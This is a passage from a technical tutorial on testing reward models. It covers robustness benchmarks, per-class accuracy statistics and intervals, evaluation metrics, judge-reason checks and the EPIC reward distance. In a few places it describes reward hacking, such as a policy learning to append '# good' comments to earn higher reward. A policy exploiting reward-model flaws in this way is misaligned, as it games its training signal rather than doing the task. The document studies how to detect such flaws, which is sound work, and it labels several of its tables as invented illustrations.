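(r(y) − s)² + α (r(y) − r(y′))²,

where r is the model's score. The second term grows when a response and its paraphrase get different scores, and α, which the team set to 10, controls how much this counts. The table compares the resulting model with one trained in the standard way, using the average over all transformations.

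| Section of RewardBench | Standard training | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

In the two chat sections, the penalty roughly halved the drop, partly because the penalised model starts from a lower score. On the transformed inputs, the penalised model scored 3 to 4 points higher than the standard model in three sections, recovering between 15% and 28% of what the standard model had lost. It scored 2 points lower on safety, possibly because the training data contained no cases aimed at safety.

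Training on paraphrases also helped with changes that look nothing like paraphrases. When each model picked the best of 64 responses, a Llama judge also preferred the penalised model's choice more often, in up to 59% of comparisons.

#### Inputs that no user would send

Wu and colleagues argue that a reward model's failures matter even on inputs that people would rarely or never write, such as a message to a pharmacy in a cipher or working code with every line marked as bad. They say that a policy in training exploits whatever its reward model has wrongly learned to reward, and that overoptimisation can then lead the policy to write things that no person would.

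This reply works for responses, which the policy writes, but not for prompts. The cipher changes only the prompt, and training a policy doesn't make its users write in code. Jailbreaks also change only the prompt, but they belong in a test because people do send them.

The comments are a realistic danger. If a policy happens to write "# good" after a few lines and earns a higher reward for it, training will make it do so more often. But nothing in training would push it to mark its own correct code as bad. A test closer to what training might produce would add "# good" to the incorrect program and leave the correct one unchanged.

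### RM-Bench and its grid of styles

reWordBench usually changes both answers in the same way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, vary the style of the right and wrong answers separately. Their opening example is a set of three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat, scored by the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B. The correct one, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes it wrong, but lowered the score by only 0.01. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer then raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

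The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code, each with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The accuracies in this grid are invented.

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
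|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 74% | 50% | 38% |
| Detailed | 88% | 75% | 52% |
| Detailed, Markdown | 93% | 86% | 76% |

Below the diagonal, the right answer has the more elaborate style. Easy accuracy is the mean of those three cells, normal accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, where the styles match, and hard accuracy is the mean of the cells above it:

easy = (88 + 93 + 86) / 3 = 89.0

normal = (74 + 75 + 76) / 3 = 75.0

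hard = (50 + 38 + 52) / 3 = 46.7.

These means are close to the actual scores of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model in October 2024, which were 89.0, 74.7 and 46.6. Its hard accuracy was only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Style presumably determines more of the comparisons when a model can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

A model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as guessing, so testers also need to look at the gap between easy and hard accuracy.

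Hard accuracy alone is not enough to choose a model. Among the 20 best models in 2024, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard accuracy, at 69.4%, but it scored only 57.5% on easy pairs, which suggests a bias towards short or plain answers. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) describes how attempts to remove length bias can create a bias like this. Some reward models add up separate scores for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and a penalty on verbosity can make a long correct answer score lower than a short wrong one.

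The best newer models have nearly closed the gap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 97.6, 96.9 and 93.5 for its strongest version, but versions built on smaller models still score between 55 and 68 on hard pairs. The base model matters even at the same size, since a version built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 86.5 and one built on Qwen3 8B scored 70.1. Ordinary training still commonly produces style bias. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on an unmodified public preference dataset, and it scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4.

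Code is still difficult for small judges. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) compared seven existing judges of about 7 billion parameters, which scored between 52% and 58% on RM-Bench's code problems. Their own best judge reached about 61% on code, compared with 91% on mathematics.

Liu and colleagues also found that reward models with higher hard accuracy on chat produced policies with less style bias, but they compared only four reward models. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between scores on their benchmark and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). This is higher than the 0.21 they found for RewardBench, but it is not conclusive.

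The grid covers only length and Markdown. The team noticed that one reward model scored code much higher when it came without any explanation, a bias that none of the nine cells would reveal.

### Relating rewards to labelled features

Paired tests usually examine a few features at a time. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, looked for many at once in a public dataset of 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every answer for 19 features. Two were intended, helpfulness and harmlessness, and they called the other 17 "spoiler" features, among them eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted a regression:

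reward = baseline for the prompt + Σ β_f x_f + error,

where x_f is 1 if the answer has feature f and 0 if not. The coefficient β_f estimates how much higher the reward is for an answer with that feature when the other labelled features are the same.

They fitted it to a small reward model before and after training on the dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09, and that for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training had therefore worked largely as intended, but eloquence still raised the reward.

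The labels also helped explain the model's errors. The model disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs. On pairs the model got wrong both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs the model got right both times. So some of the apparent errors probably reflect bad or debatable human labels.

The method works on answers without rewriting them and can compare many features on one scale. But it can't show that a feature causes the reward. If harmless answers also tend to be polite and nobody has labelled politeness, the regression's estimate for harmlessness will include the effect of politeness. The method also depends on a language model's labels, and Revel and colleagues found that some of these changed when a different model did the labelling.

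They therefore ran a rewriting test on 1% of the pairs. Accuracy fell from 74% to 71%, and tone was the only feature with a statistically significant effect. When rewriting made the preferred answer less positive, the odds that a correct ranking became wrong rose by 13%. This kind of regression is a good way to find features the reward model may respond to, and testers can then check each one with pairs that differ only in that feature.

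### Probing the internal representations

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested what information a reward model's internal representation contains. In a scalar reward model, the score is h · w, where the vector h is the final internal representation and w is a fixed list of weights. They left the reward model unchanged and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label, such as whether the response is harmful, from h. If the probe succeeds on new responses, h contains that information.

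The MRMBench benchmark has probes for six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each probe trains on about 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses and then classifies about 1,000 others. The easy version has two classes per dimension, and the hard version has three.

On the easy version, the best 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 79.6%, and Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively. A baseline reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on public preference data, scored 75.2%. The two models differed most on harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%) and by 2 to 5 points on the other five dimensions. Both were trained as reward models, so comparing them can't show how much of this information about preferences the underlying language model already contained.

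A probe also can't show whether the reward depends on the information it finds. Suppose h has two numbers, the first for length and the second for correctness, and w is (1, 0). A probe can predict correctness perfectly from h, but the reward depends only on length. For the same reason, a high probe score for verbosity is neither good nor bad by itself. A low score for correctness is more informative, because a model can hardly reward correctness if its vector contains little information about it, although a more complex probe might still find some.

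The team trained ten reward models from two base models, using different amounts of data, and then used each reward model to train a policy. Probe accuracy correlated with the policy's win rate at above 0.8 in every dimension. But more training data and a larger base model could improve both, so the correlation may not hold for reward models that differ in other ways.

The vectors can also be used to flag responses unlike any the testers have labelled. Wang and colleagues grouped the vectors of labelled responses into clusters and measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster centre. During reinforcement learning, they skipped updates on responses that were too far away. The resulting policy won 62.5% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with about 57% for standard training and 54% for skipping the same number of responses at random. They ran each method only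 once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

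## Measuring and reporting accuracy in each class of situations

A reward model's measured accuracy would differ somewhat if the test used another sample of cases from the same class. This variation hardly matters for one overall score based on thousands of cases, but it matters a lot once testers split those cases into 20 or 50 classes and score each one. A team that ignores it may spend weeks fixing weaknesses that don't exist.

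### How many cases a class needs

If a reward model is right on a share p of n independent cases, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n). About 95% of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, and this distance is the margin of error. Solving for n gives

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin².

Measuring an accuracy near 90% with a margin of 3 points takes about 384 cases (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009). Halving the margin takes four times as many.

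A random sample rarely contains enough cases from a small class to measure accuracy precisely. In the pharmacy example, answers citing a source are 2% of all answers before training, and reward model B is right on 85% of them. A random sample of 1,000 answers has about 20 that cite a source, which gives a margin of error of 16 points.

The resulting interval would run from 69% to 101%, which is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), is unreliable below a few hundred cases. If the model gets all 20 cases right, the interval shrinks to zero width, as if 20 cases had proved perfection. Even with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time in their simulations. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which runs between

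[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 17 right out of 20, this gives 64% to 95%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%.

In some classes, such as lethal doses, testers hope to see no errors at all. If there are none in n cases, the true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 cases without an error put it below about 1%. (A model with an error rate of 1% would get through 300 cases without an error only 4.9% of the time.)

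#### Cases that share a prompt

These formulas assume independent cases, but many tests use several comparisons per prompt, such as the nine in RM-Bench. A reward model that misunderstands the prompt may fail most of them together, so nine comparisons on one prompt provide less information than comparisons on nine separate prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this correlation. If every prompt has m comparisons and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured accuracy grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 9 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5, so 900 comparisons give the same precision as 180 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times the ordinary one.

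Judges that write out their reasoning may give different verdicts on the same case, which adds another source of noise. Testers can ask for several verdicts per case and average them, counting the average as one case. In an example of Miller's where difficulty is spread evenly, averaging four verdicts halves the variance of the score, and no number of verdicts can cut it by more than two thirds.

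#### Comparing two reward models

Two reward models usually take the same test, and testers should compare them case by case. Suppose A is right on 360 of 400 pairs and B on 348, a lead of 3 points. Treating the two results as separate samples gives a margin of 4.4 points, so the lead could be chance. But suppose the models disagree on only 28 pairs, with A right on 20 of them and B on 8. The standard error of the difference is then

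√[(28/400 − 0.03²) / 400] = 0.013,

and the margin is 2.6 points, so A's lead is probably real. The easy pairs that both models get right, and the hard ones that both get wrong, no longer add noise.

### Sampling each class separately

Testers can avoid having too few cases in a class by deciding in advance how many to draw from each, which statisticians call stratified sampling. The table compares two ways of dividing 1,000 labels among the classes when testing reward model B.

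| Class | Random sample | Margin | Separate samples | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 900 | ±2.0 | 400 | ±2.9 |
| Answers stating a dose | 80 | ±7.1 | 300 | ±3.7 |
| Answers citing a source | 20 | ±15.6 | 300 | ±4.0 |
| **Overall, mix before training** | | **±1.9** | | **±2.7** |
| **Overall, mix after training** | | **±3.2** | | **±2.1** |

When testers sample each class separately, they have to weight each class's accuracy by its share of the mix to get the overall score. Pooling the 1,000 cases would give 87.9%, but the correct figure for the mix before training is 89.7%. The margin of error uses the same weights, with a standard error of √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where W is the class's share, p is its accuracy and n is its number of test cases.

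The random sample gives a more precise estimate of overall accuracy for the mix it came from. But after training, the rare classes make up 40% of the answers, and the separate samples give a more precise overall estimate, as well as much more precise estimates for the rare classes.

Standard formulas for dividing up the labels aim for a precise overall score, not a precise score for each class. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) describes Neyman allocation, which makes the overall score as precise as possible by sampling each class in proportion to its share times the standard deviation of its results. For reward model B, it would assign about 24 of the 1,000 labels to answers citing a source, hardly more than the random sample does. Testers who want to report on every class should first set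 a minimum number of labels for each, then use a formula to divide the rest.

Their other methods can save labels within a class. In tests on image classifiers, they grouped cases by how likely the classifier was to be right and sampled from each group. On some datasets this needed about a tenth of the labels for the same precision, and on others it saved nothing. Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than a plain random sample, because it depends on guesses about how much results vary in each group.

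Another method estimates accuracy from predictions on unlabelled cases, then corrects the estimate using labelled ones. Suppose a second judge predicts that the reward model is right on 91% of 10,000 unlabelled pairs, but on 300 labelled pairs the judge's predictions are 2 points too high on average. Subtracting that error gives an estimate of 89%. Fogliato and colleagues found this method reliable only when they first adjusted the predictions to match observed frequencies.

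### Why the worst class looks worse than it is

Suppose a reward model has a true accuracy of exactly 90% in each of 20 classes, and testers draw 100 cases from each. The standard error in each class is 3 percentage points, and the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 84% on average. In almost four out of five such tests, at least one class will score 85% or less, and someone will probably look for a reason even though the low score is due to chance. With 400 cases per class, the lowest score still averages only about 87%.

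Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in studies of whether models work equally well for different social groups. They simulated 5,000 people split into 5 to 150 equal groups. All six measures of unevenness they tested, including the gap between the best and worst group, came out too high, and the excess grew with the number of groups. A reward model tested on 50 classes will therefore look more uneven than the same model tested on 10 classes with the same total number of cases.

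The most convincing way to correct the bias from singling out the lowest-scoring classes is to retest those few classes on fresh cases and report only the new results. If a class scored lowest by bad luck, its score will probably rise on the new cases. Averaging the old and new results would bring back part of the bias.

If new labels are too expensive, testers can estimate how much of the variation between class scores is noise. Lum and colleagues subtract the average squared standard error from the variance of the class scores. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and each has a standard error of 3. The true variance is then about 25 − 9 = 16, for a standard deviation of 4 points. Testers can also multiply each score's distance from the average by 16/25, a method called shrinkage. If the average is 90%, a class that scored 80% gets an estimate of 83.6%.

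Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing cases from the sample many times, needs extra care here because the redrawing adds its own noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equally accurate groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero, even after one correction for noise. Correcting for noise from both the original sampling and the redrawing raised the share of intervals containing zero to over 99%.

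When a test set has many classes, the confidence interval for each class also needs to be wider. Out of twenty 95% intervals, one will miss the true value on average. To keep the chance of any miss among all twenty near 5%, testers can use 3.02 standard errors instead of 1.96. For a class with 100 cases and 90% accuracy, this widens the margin of error from 5.9 to 9.1 percentage points.

### What each measure misses

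Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair equally. Suppose four answers have the true order A, B, C, D. One reward model swaps A and B, and another swaps C and D. Both get five of the six pairs right, but only the second would pick the best answer in best-of-four sampling. Both would fail the exact-match measure in *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese reward models, because that measure requires every pair for a prompt to be in the right order.

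Choosing the best of four answers is closer to how developers use a reward model than comparing pairs. As *RMGAP* (2026) notes, one misordered pair is enough to fail a case. If a model is right on 90% of pairs and its mistakes are independent, it ranks the correct answer above all three wrong ones 73% of the time. The real figure is usually higher, because an underrated correct answer tends to lose several comparisons at once. Zhou and colleagues found that best-of-n scores on RMB were much lower than pairwise scores and separated the models better. But best-of-n ignores the order of the other answers, which matters in reinforcement learning. Unless testers weight errors by harm, both measures count preferring a slightly clumsy answer the same as preferring a dangerous one.

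*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* simulates best-of-n sampling and records the highest quality that the chosen answers reach at any n, as well as their quality at n = 32. If quality at n = 32 is below the peak, this is a sign of overoptimisation.

#### Rank correlation and the ROC curve

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. Within a prompt, it adds little to pairwise accuracy, since Kendall's version is twice that accuracy minus 1 when there are no ties. Between language models, it can be high despite many mistakes on individual answers, because the mistakes cancel out when testers average over thousands of answers. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, two judges agreed with voters on 65.7% and 65.3% of pairs, but their rankings of the 20 language models had correlations of 0.97 and 0.85 with the voters' ranking. That may be why this measure was almost uninformative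 about the nine trained policies.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, applies when each response is either right or wrong. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right response scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. On the automatically checked problems, it predicted the nine policies better than the other measures. But if testers pool responses from different prompts, the AUC also depends on how scores compare between prompts. For example, if the right and wrong answers score 5 and 4 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another, pairwise accuracy is 100%, but the pooled AUC is 75%, because the right answer with a score of 1 loses to the wrong one with a score of 4. PPE avoided this by rescaling the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1.

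#### Squared error and calibration

Where the true reward is a number, testers can average the squared difference between it and the predicted reward. A low squared error guarantees good pairwise predictions. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* proves such a bound. It holds because the Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of at most 1/4, so the error in a predicted probability is at most a quarter of the sum of the two score errors. Good pairwise predictions don't guarantee a low squared error, since adding 10 to every score can make the squared error large without changing any comparison.

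A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens, so that it is right on 80% of the pairs where it predicts 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted probability|,

where each bin holds pairs with similar predictions. If a model is right on 85% of the 600 pairs where it predicts about 95%, and on 65% of the 400 pairs where it predicts 65%, its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), combines calibration with the ability to tell good from bad.

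Test sets usually list the preferred item in a fixed position. A model that rightly gives that item a 60% chance of being preferred in a close comparison would then look underconfident, because the item in that position is always the preferred one. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including each pair in both orders. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests reward models on control tasks, keeps one order and plots calibration for only half of the probability range.

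A reward model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated in individual classes. If a model is 80% confident in its choices in two equally common classes, and is right on 90% of pairs in one and 70% in the other, its overall accuracy is 80% and it looks perfectly calibrated. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, formalise this distinction for rankings. They also found that the better calibrated reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard were usually, but not always, more accurate.

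Calibration applies to comparisons between answers, not to the score of a single answer. A developer who wants to block every answer with less than a 90% chance of being correct therefore has to fit a separate conversion from scores to probabilities, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains.

The table shows how three harmless-looking changes to a language model's reward scores affect these measures and the policy.

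| Change | Pairwise accuracy, best of four | Pooled AUC | Squared error | Calibration of pairs | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 10 to every score | Same | Same | Changes | Same | Same |
| Add a different number for each prompt | Same | Changes | Changes | Same | Same |
| Double every score | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Drifts further |

Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty for drifting from the original policy, unless the developer rescales the scores. In control tasks, adding 10 to the score at every step rewards the policy for prolonging episodes that can end early.

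*RewardUQ* tests reward models that give a range for each score, for instance from the spread between several copies of the model. It counts a verdict as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. Two models may both be 85% accurate, but if one is confidently wrong on 2% of pairs and the other on 10%, the second is riskier. In the paper's tests, a model's size and initial weights affected the results more than the method of producing the ranges.

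Many measures rank reward models similarly. Malik and colleagues compared five benchmark scores, some based on pairs of answers and others on larger sets, for the 17 reward models they had used in training, and found correlations between the scores of 0.89 to 0.98. Three of the 17 models were very poor, which raises all the correlations, so the measures may agree less on which of several good models is best.

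### Checking the reasons as well as the verdict

When a judge explains its verdicts, testers can check the explanations too. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other. They then trained a policy with each judge. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed while its reward was still rising.

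They suspected that RRM-32B often picked the right answer for a bad reason. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge prefers the kinder answer because it has bullet points. To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each pair of answers, based on the correct label or, for the HelpSteer3 benchmark, on comments from human reviewers. Gemini then checked whether the judge's explanation gave the same decisive reason. The fidelity score (F-score) is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

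The table shows HelpSteer3 results and each policy's average over eight tests. "RLVR" judges received further training on verdicts alone, and "R-Align" judges on both verdicts and reasons.

| Judge | Accuracy | F-score | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 54.8 (inferred) |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| RLVR-14B | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| RLVR-8B | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
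| R-Align-8B | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| R-Align-14B | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |

The F-score had a correlation of 0.947 with the policies' results, compared with only 0.366 for plain accuracy. The gap was just as wide on the other two benchmarks. Lai and colleagues don't state how many judges these correlations cover, but both HelpSteer3 correlations are consistent with the seven judges in the table if RRM-32B's policy averaged about 54.8.

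With seven judges, the 95% intervals for the correlations are roughly 0.68 to 0.99 for the F-score and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. Most of the gap between the two correlations comes from RRM-32B. Without it, they are 0.90 and 0.81, so the evidence that the F-score predicts better comes largely from one failed training run. Small differences in the F-score also predicted little. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone lowered its F-score by more than 4 points, yet its policy did slightly better.

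The two judges with the highest F-scores had trained on Gemini's explanations and may have learned more from them than how to give the right reason. Gemini wrote the references and did the checking, so a judge that reasons like Gemini has an advantage. People checked 53 of Gemini's decisions and mostly agreed with them (F1 of 0.90). A judge's explanation may also not reflect the real cause of its verdict. Still, the check takes little compute compared with a training run, and it would have alerted testers to a problem with RRM-32B that its accuracy did not reveal. Scalar models give no reasons, so testers have to rely on pairs that differ in one feature.

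### An example report

A report on a reward model should let readers find the classes where the model is less accurate, see how certain each figure is, and calculate a score that fits their own use of the model. This example report covers an invented reward model for the pharmacy assistant. Each case consists of a pair of answers to the same prompt, and no two cases share a prompt.

| Class | Cases | Accuracy | 95% interval | Share before training | Share after training |
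|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and opening hours | 300 | 95% | 92–97% | 40% | 25% |
| Requests to refuse | 300 | 92% | 88–95% | 8% | 4% |
| Side effects | 300 | 91% | 87–94% | 20% | 18% |
| Adult doses | 300 | 88% | 84–91% | 10% | 15% |
| Drug interactions | 300 | 85% | 81–89% | 12% | 10% |
| Answers citing a source | 300 | 84% | 79–88% | 3% | 12% |
| Outdated tool output | 60 | 80% | 68–88% | 5% | 4% |
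| Children's doses | 300 | 79% | 74–83% | 2% | 12% |

| Summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Lowest class, retested on 300 fresh cases | 81% (76–85%) |
| Lower quartile of the class scores | 82% |
| Combined score, classes weighted equally | 86.8% ± 1.8 |
| Combined score, mix before training | 90.7% ± 1.5 |
| Combined score, mix after training | 88.3% ± 1.4 |

The retest confirms that children's doses are a weakness, and training has made cases involving them six times as common. The class for outdated tool output needs more cases to determine whether it is weak too. The lower quartile, here the midpoint between the second- and third-lowest classes, depends less on a single unlucky class than the minimum does. Low quantiles were also the better predictors in the experiment with nine policies. Since accuracy within the classes may have changed along with the mix, the report should give the dates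 of the policy sample and the test cases.

If several cases share a prompt, the table also needs a column for the number of prompts, as Miller recommends, and its intervals should be clustered by prompt. A report on a new version should also give the case-by-case difference from the old version in each class, with its own interval.

Testers should also publish the result for every case, with its class and prompt, or share it privately if the test set is secret. Readers can then apply their own weights or compare another reward model on the same cases. *evalci* (2026), a small Python library, takes a table of per-case results and computes the intervals, significance tests and corrections for comparing many models.

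## Testing across a whole state space when the true reward is known

A simulator can compute the true reward of any transition, so testers don't need people to label cases. They can place a simulated robot in any state, score its next transition with the reward model, and compare that score with the true reward. This lets them test far more situations than a labelled set would contain, including states that no policy has reached.

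Comparing the learned rewards with the true ones is difficult because the squared error can be large even when both reward functions lead to exactly the same behaviour.

### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Rescaling every reward by the same positive number can make the squared error arbitrarily large without changing which policy is best. Worse, the error can be small when the learned reward is badly wrong. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that if every reward is tiny, flipping all the signs hardly changes the numbers but reverses the ranking of all policies.

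Potential shaping is less obvious. It uses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. The shaped reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 5, every other state has 0, and γ is 0.9. A robot gains 4.5 when it enters the doorway and loses 5 when it leaves one step later. The loss comes a step later, so it counts as 4.5, and the robot gains nothing by walking in and out.

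The same cancellation happens along any path. Over an endless episode, shaping changes the total discounted reward by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy that starts there gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Designers often add shaping because it can make learning much faster, for instance by rewarding a robot for getting closer to its goal. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that any other term added to the reward will change the best policy in some environment.

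A reward model can pick up both kinds of change from its training data, so a fair test has to ignore them.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance between reward functions called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which takes three steps to compute.

1. Choose a coverage distribution, which is the test distribution over transitions, and draw transitions from it. Also choose a distribution over states and one over actions, usually from the same data.
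2. Convert both reward functions to a canonical form that removes any shaping:

   C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here E is an average over states S and S′ and actions A, all drawn independently.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over the sampled transitions, and convert it to the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2).

The averages in the second step estimate the reward that normally follows s and s′. If shaping raises the potential of s, it lowers the reward of every transition that leaves s by the same amount. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s therefore cancels the effect. The correlation in the third step does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

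The distance runs from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of √0.05, or about 0.22, and a correlation of 0.99 still gives about 0.07. Unrelated rewards have a distance of about 0.71, and exactly opposite ones have a distance of 1.

#### An example with two rooms

In an invented environment, a robot can be in the hall or the kitchen. At each step it either stays or moves to the other room, and it earns a reward of 1 if it ends the step in the kitchen. The discount factor is 0.5 and all four transitions have equal weight. Model X doubles the true reward and adds shaping with a potential of 4 for the kitchen. Model Y rewards the robot for entering the kitchen but not for staying there. Model Z gives slightly more reward for the hall than for the kitchen.

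| Transition | True reward | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Hall to kitchen | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Kitchen to hall | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Kitchen to kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| **Mean squared error** | | **6.5** | **0.25** | **0.36** |
| **EPIC distance** | | **0** | **0.53** | **1** |
| **Best policy** | Stay in kitchen | Stay in kitchen | Go back and forth | Stay in hall |

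Squared error makes X look by far the worst, although it is the only model that leads to the right behaviour. To see how EPIC corrects this, take X's reward of 4 for moving from the hall to the kitchen. X's average reward is 2 for transitions that start in the hall, −2 for those that start in the kitchen, and 0 overall. The canonical reward is

4 + 0.5 × (−2) − 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 1.

The same calculation for all four transitions, in table order, gives −1, 1, −1 and 1. For the true reward, it gives −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. The first set is twice the second, so the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0.

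EPIC is another combined score, but testers can break it down by class of transition. If they rescale both canonical rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the squared EPIC distance is a quarter of the average squared difference between them, and each class contributes a known part of that average. For model Y, whose errors are in the kitchen, transitions that start there account for 95% of the squared distance. The breakdown locates errors only roughly, because the averages used to compute the canonical form spread an error on one transition to others.

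#### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret of a policy that is optimal for the reward model is at most

16 × K × (size of the true reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ).

K is the frequency ratio from the earlier bound on test error, applied to the transitions that the best policies make. Spreading the weight evenly over all transitions keeps K finite, but K can still reach 40,000 in a grid of 100 cells with four actions.

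The bound is loose even in the best case, K = 1. If every true reward is either 1 or −1 and γ is 0.99, the regret of any policy is at most 200, and a distance of 0.1 guarantees only that it is at most 160. In practice, the case for EPIC depends on experiments.

### Random, expert and mixed behaviour

Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a simulated maze where a point must move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained four reward models. One learned directly from true rewards, and one learned from preferences between trajectories, labelled using the true reward. The other two used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They also wrote a fifth reward function, Mirage, to defeat their own method. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

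They measured each model's distance from the true reward using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two. Then they trained new policies on each model, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The returns in the table are total true rewards, averaged over nine training runs. Higher (less negative) returns are better.

| Reward function | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixed | Return, original maze | Return, unseen maze |
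|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Trained on true rewards | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Trained on preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | less than 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

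Changing the behaviour used for testing changed each of the four learned models' distances by less than a factor of two and left their ranking the same. Mirage's result depended heavily on the behaviour. It looked better than every learned model when tested with either the expert or random movement, because the expert never goes near the false goal and random movement rarely gets that far. Testing with the mixture revealed the problem because the expert's moves take the point around the wall and the random moves then take it off the direct route.

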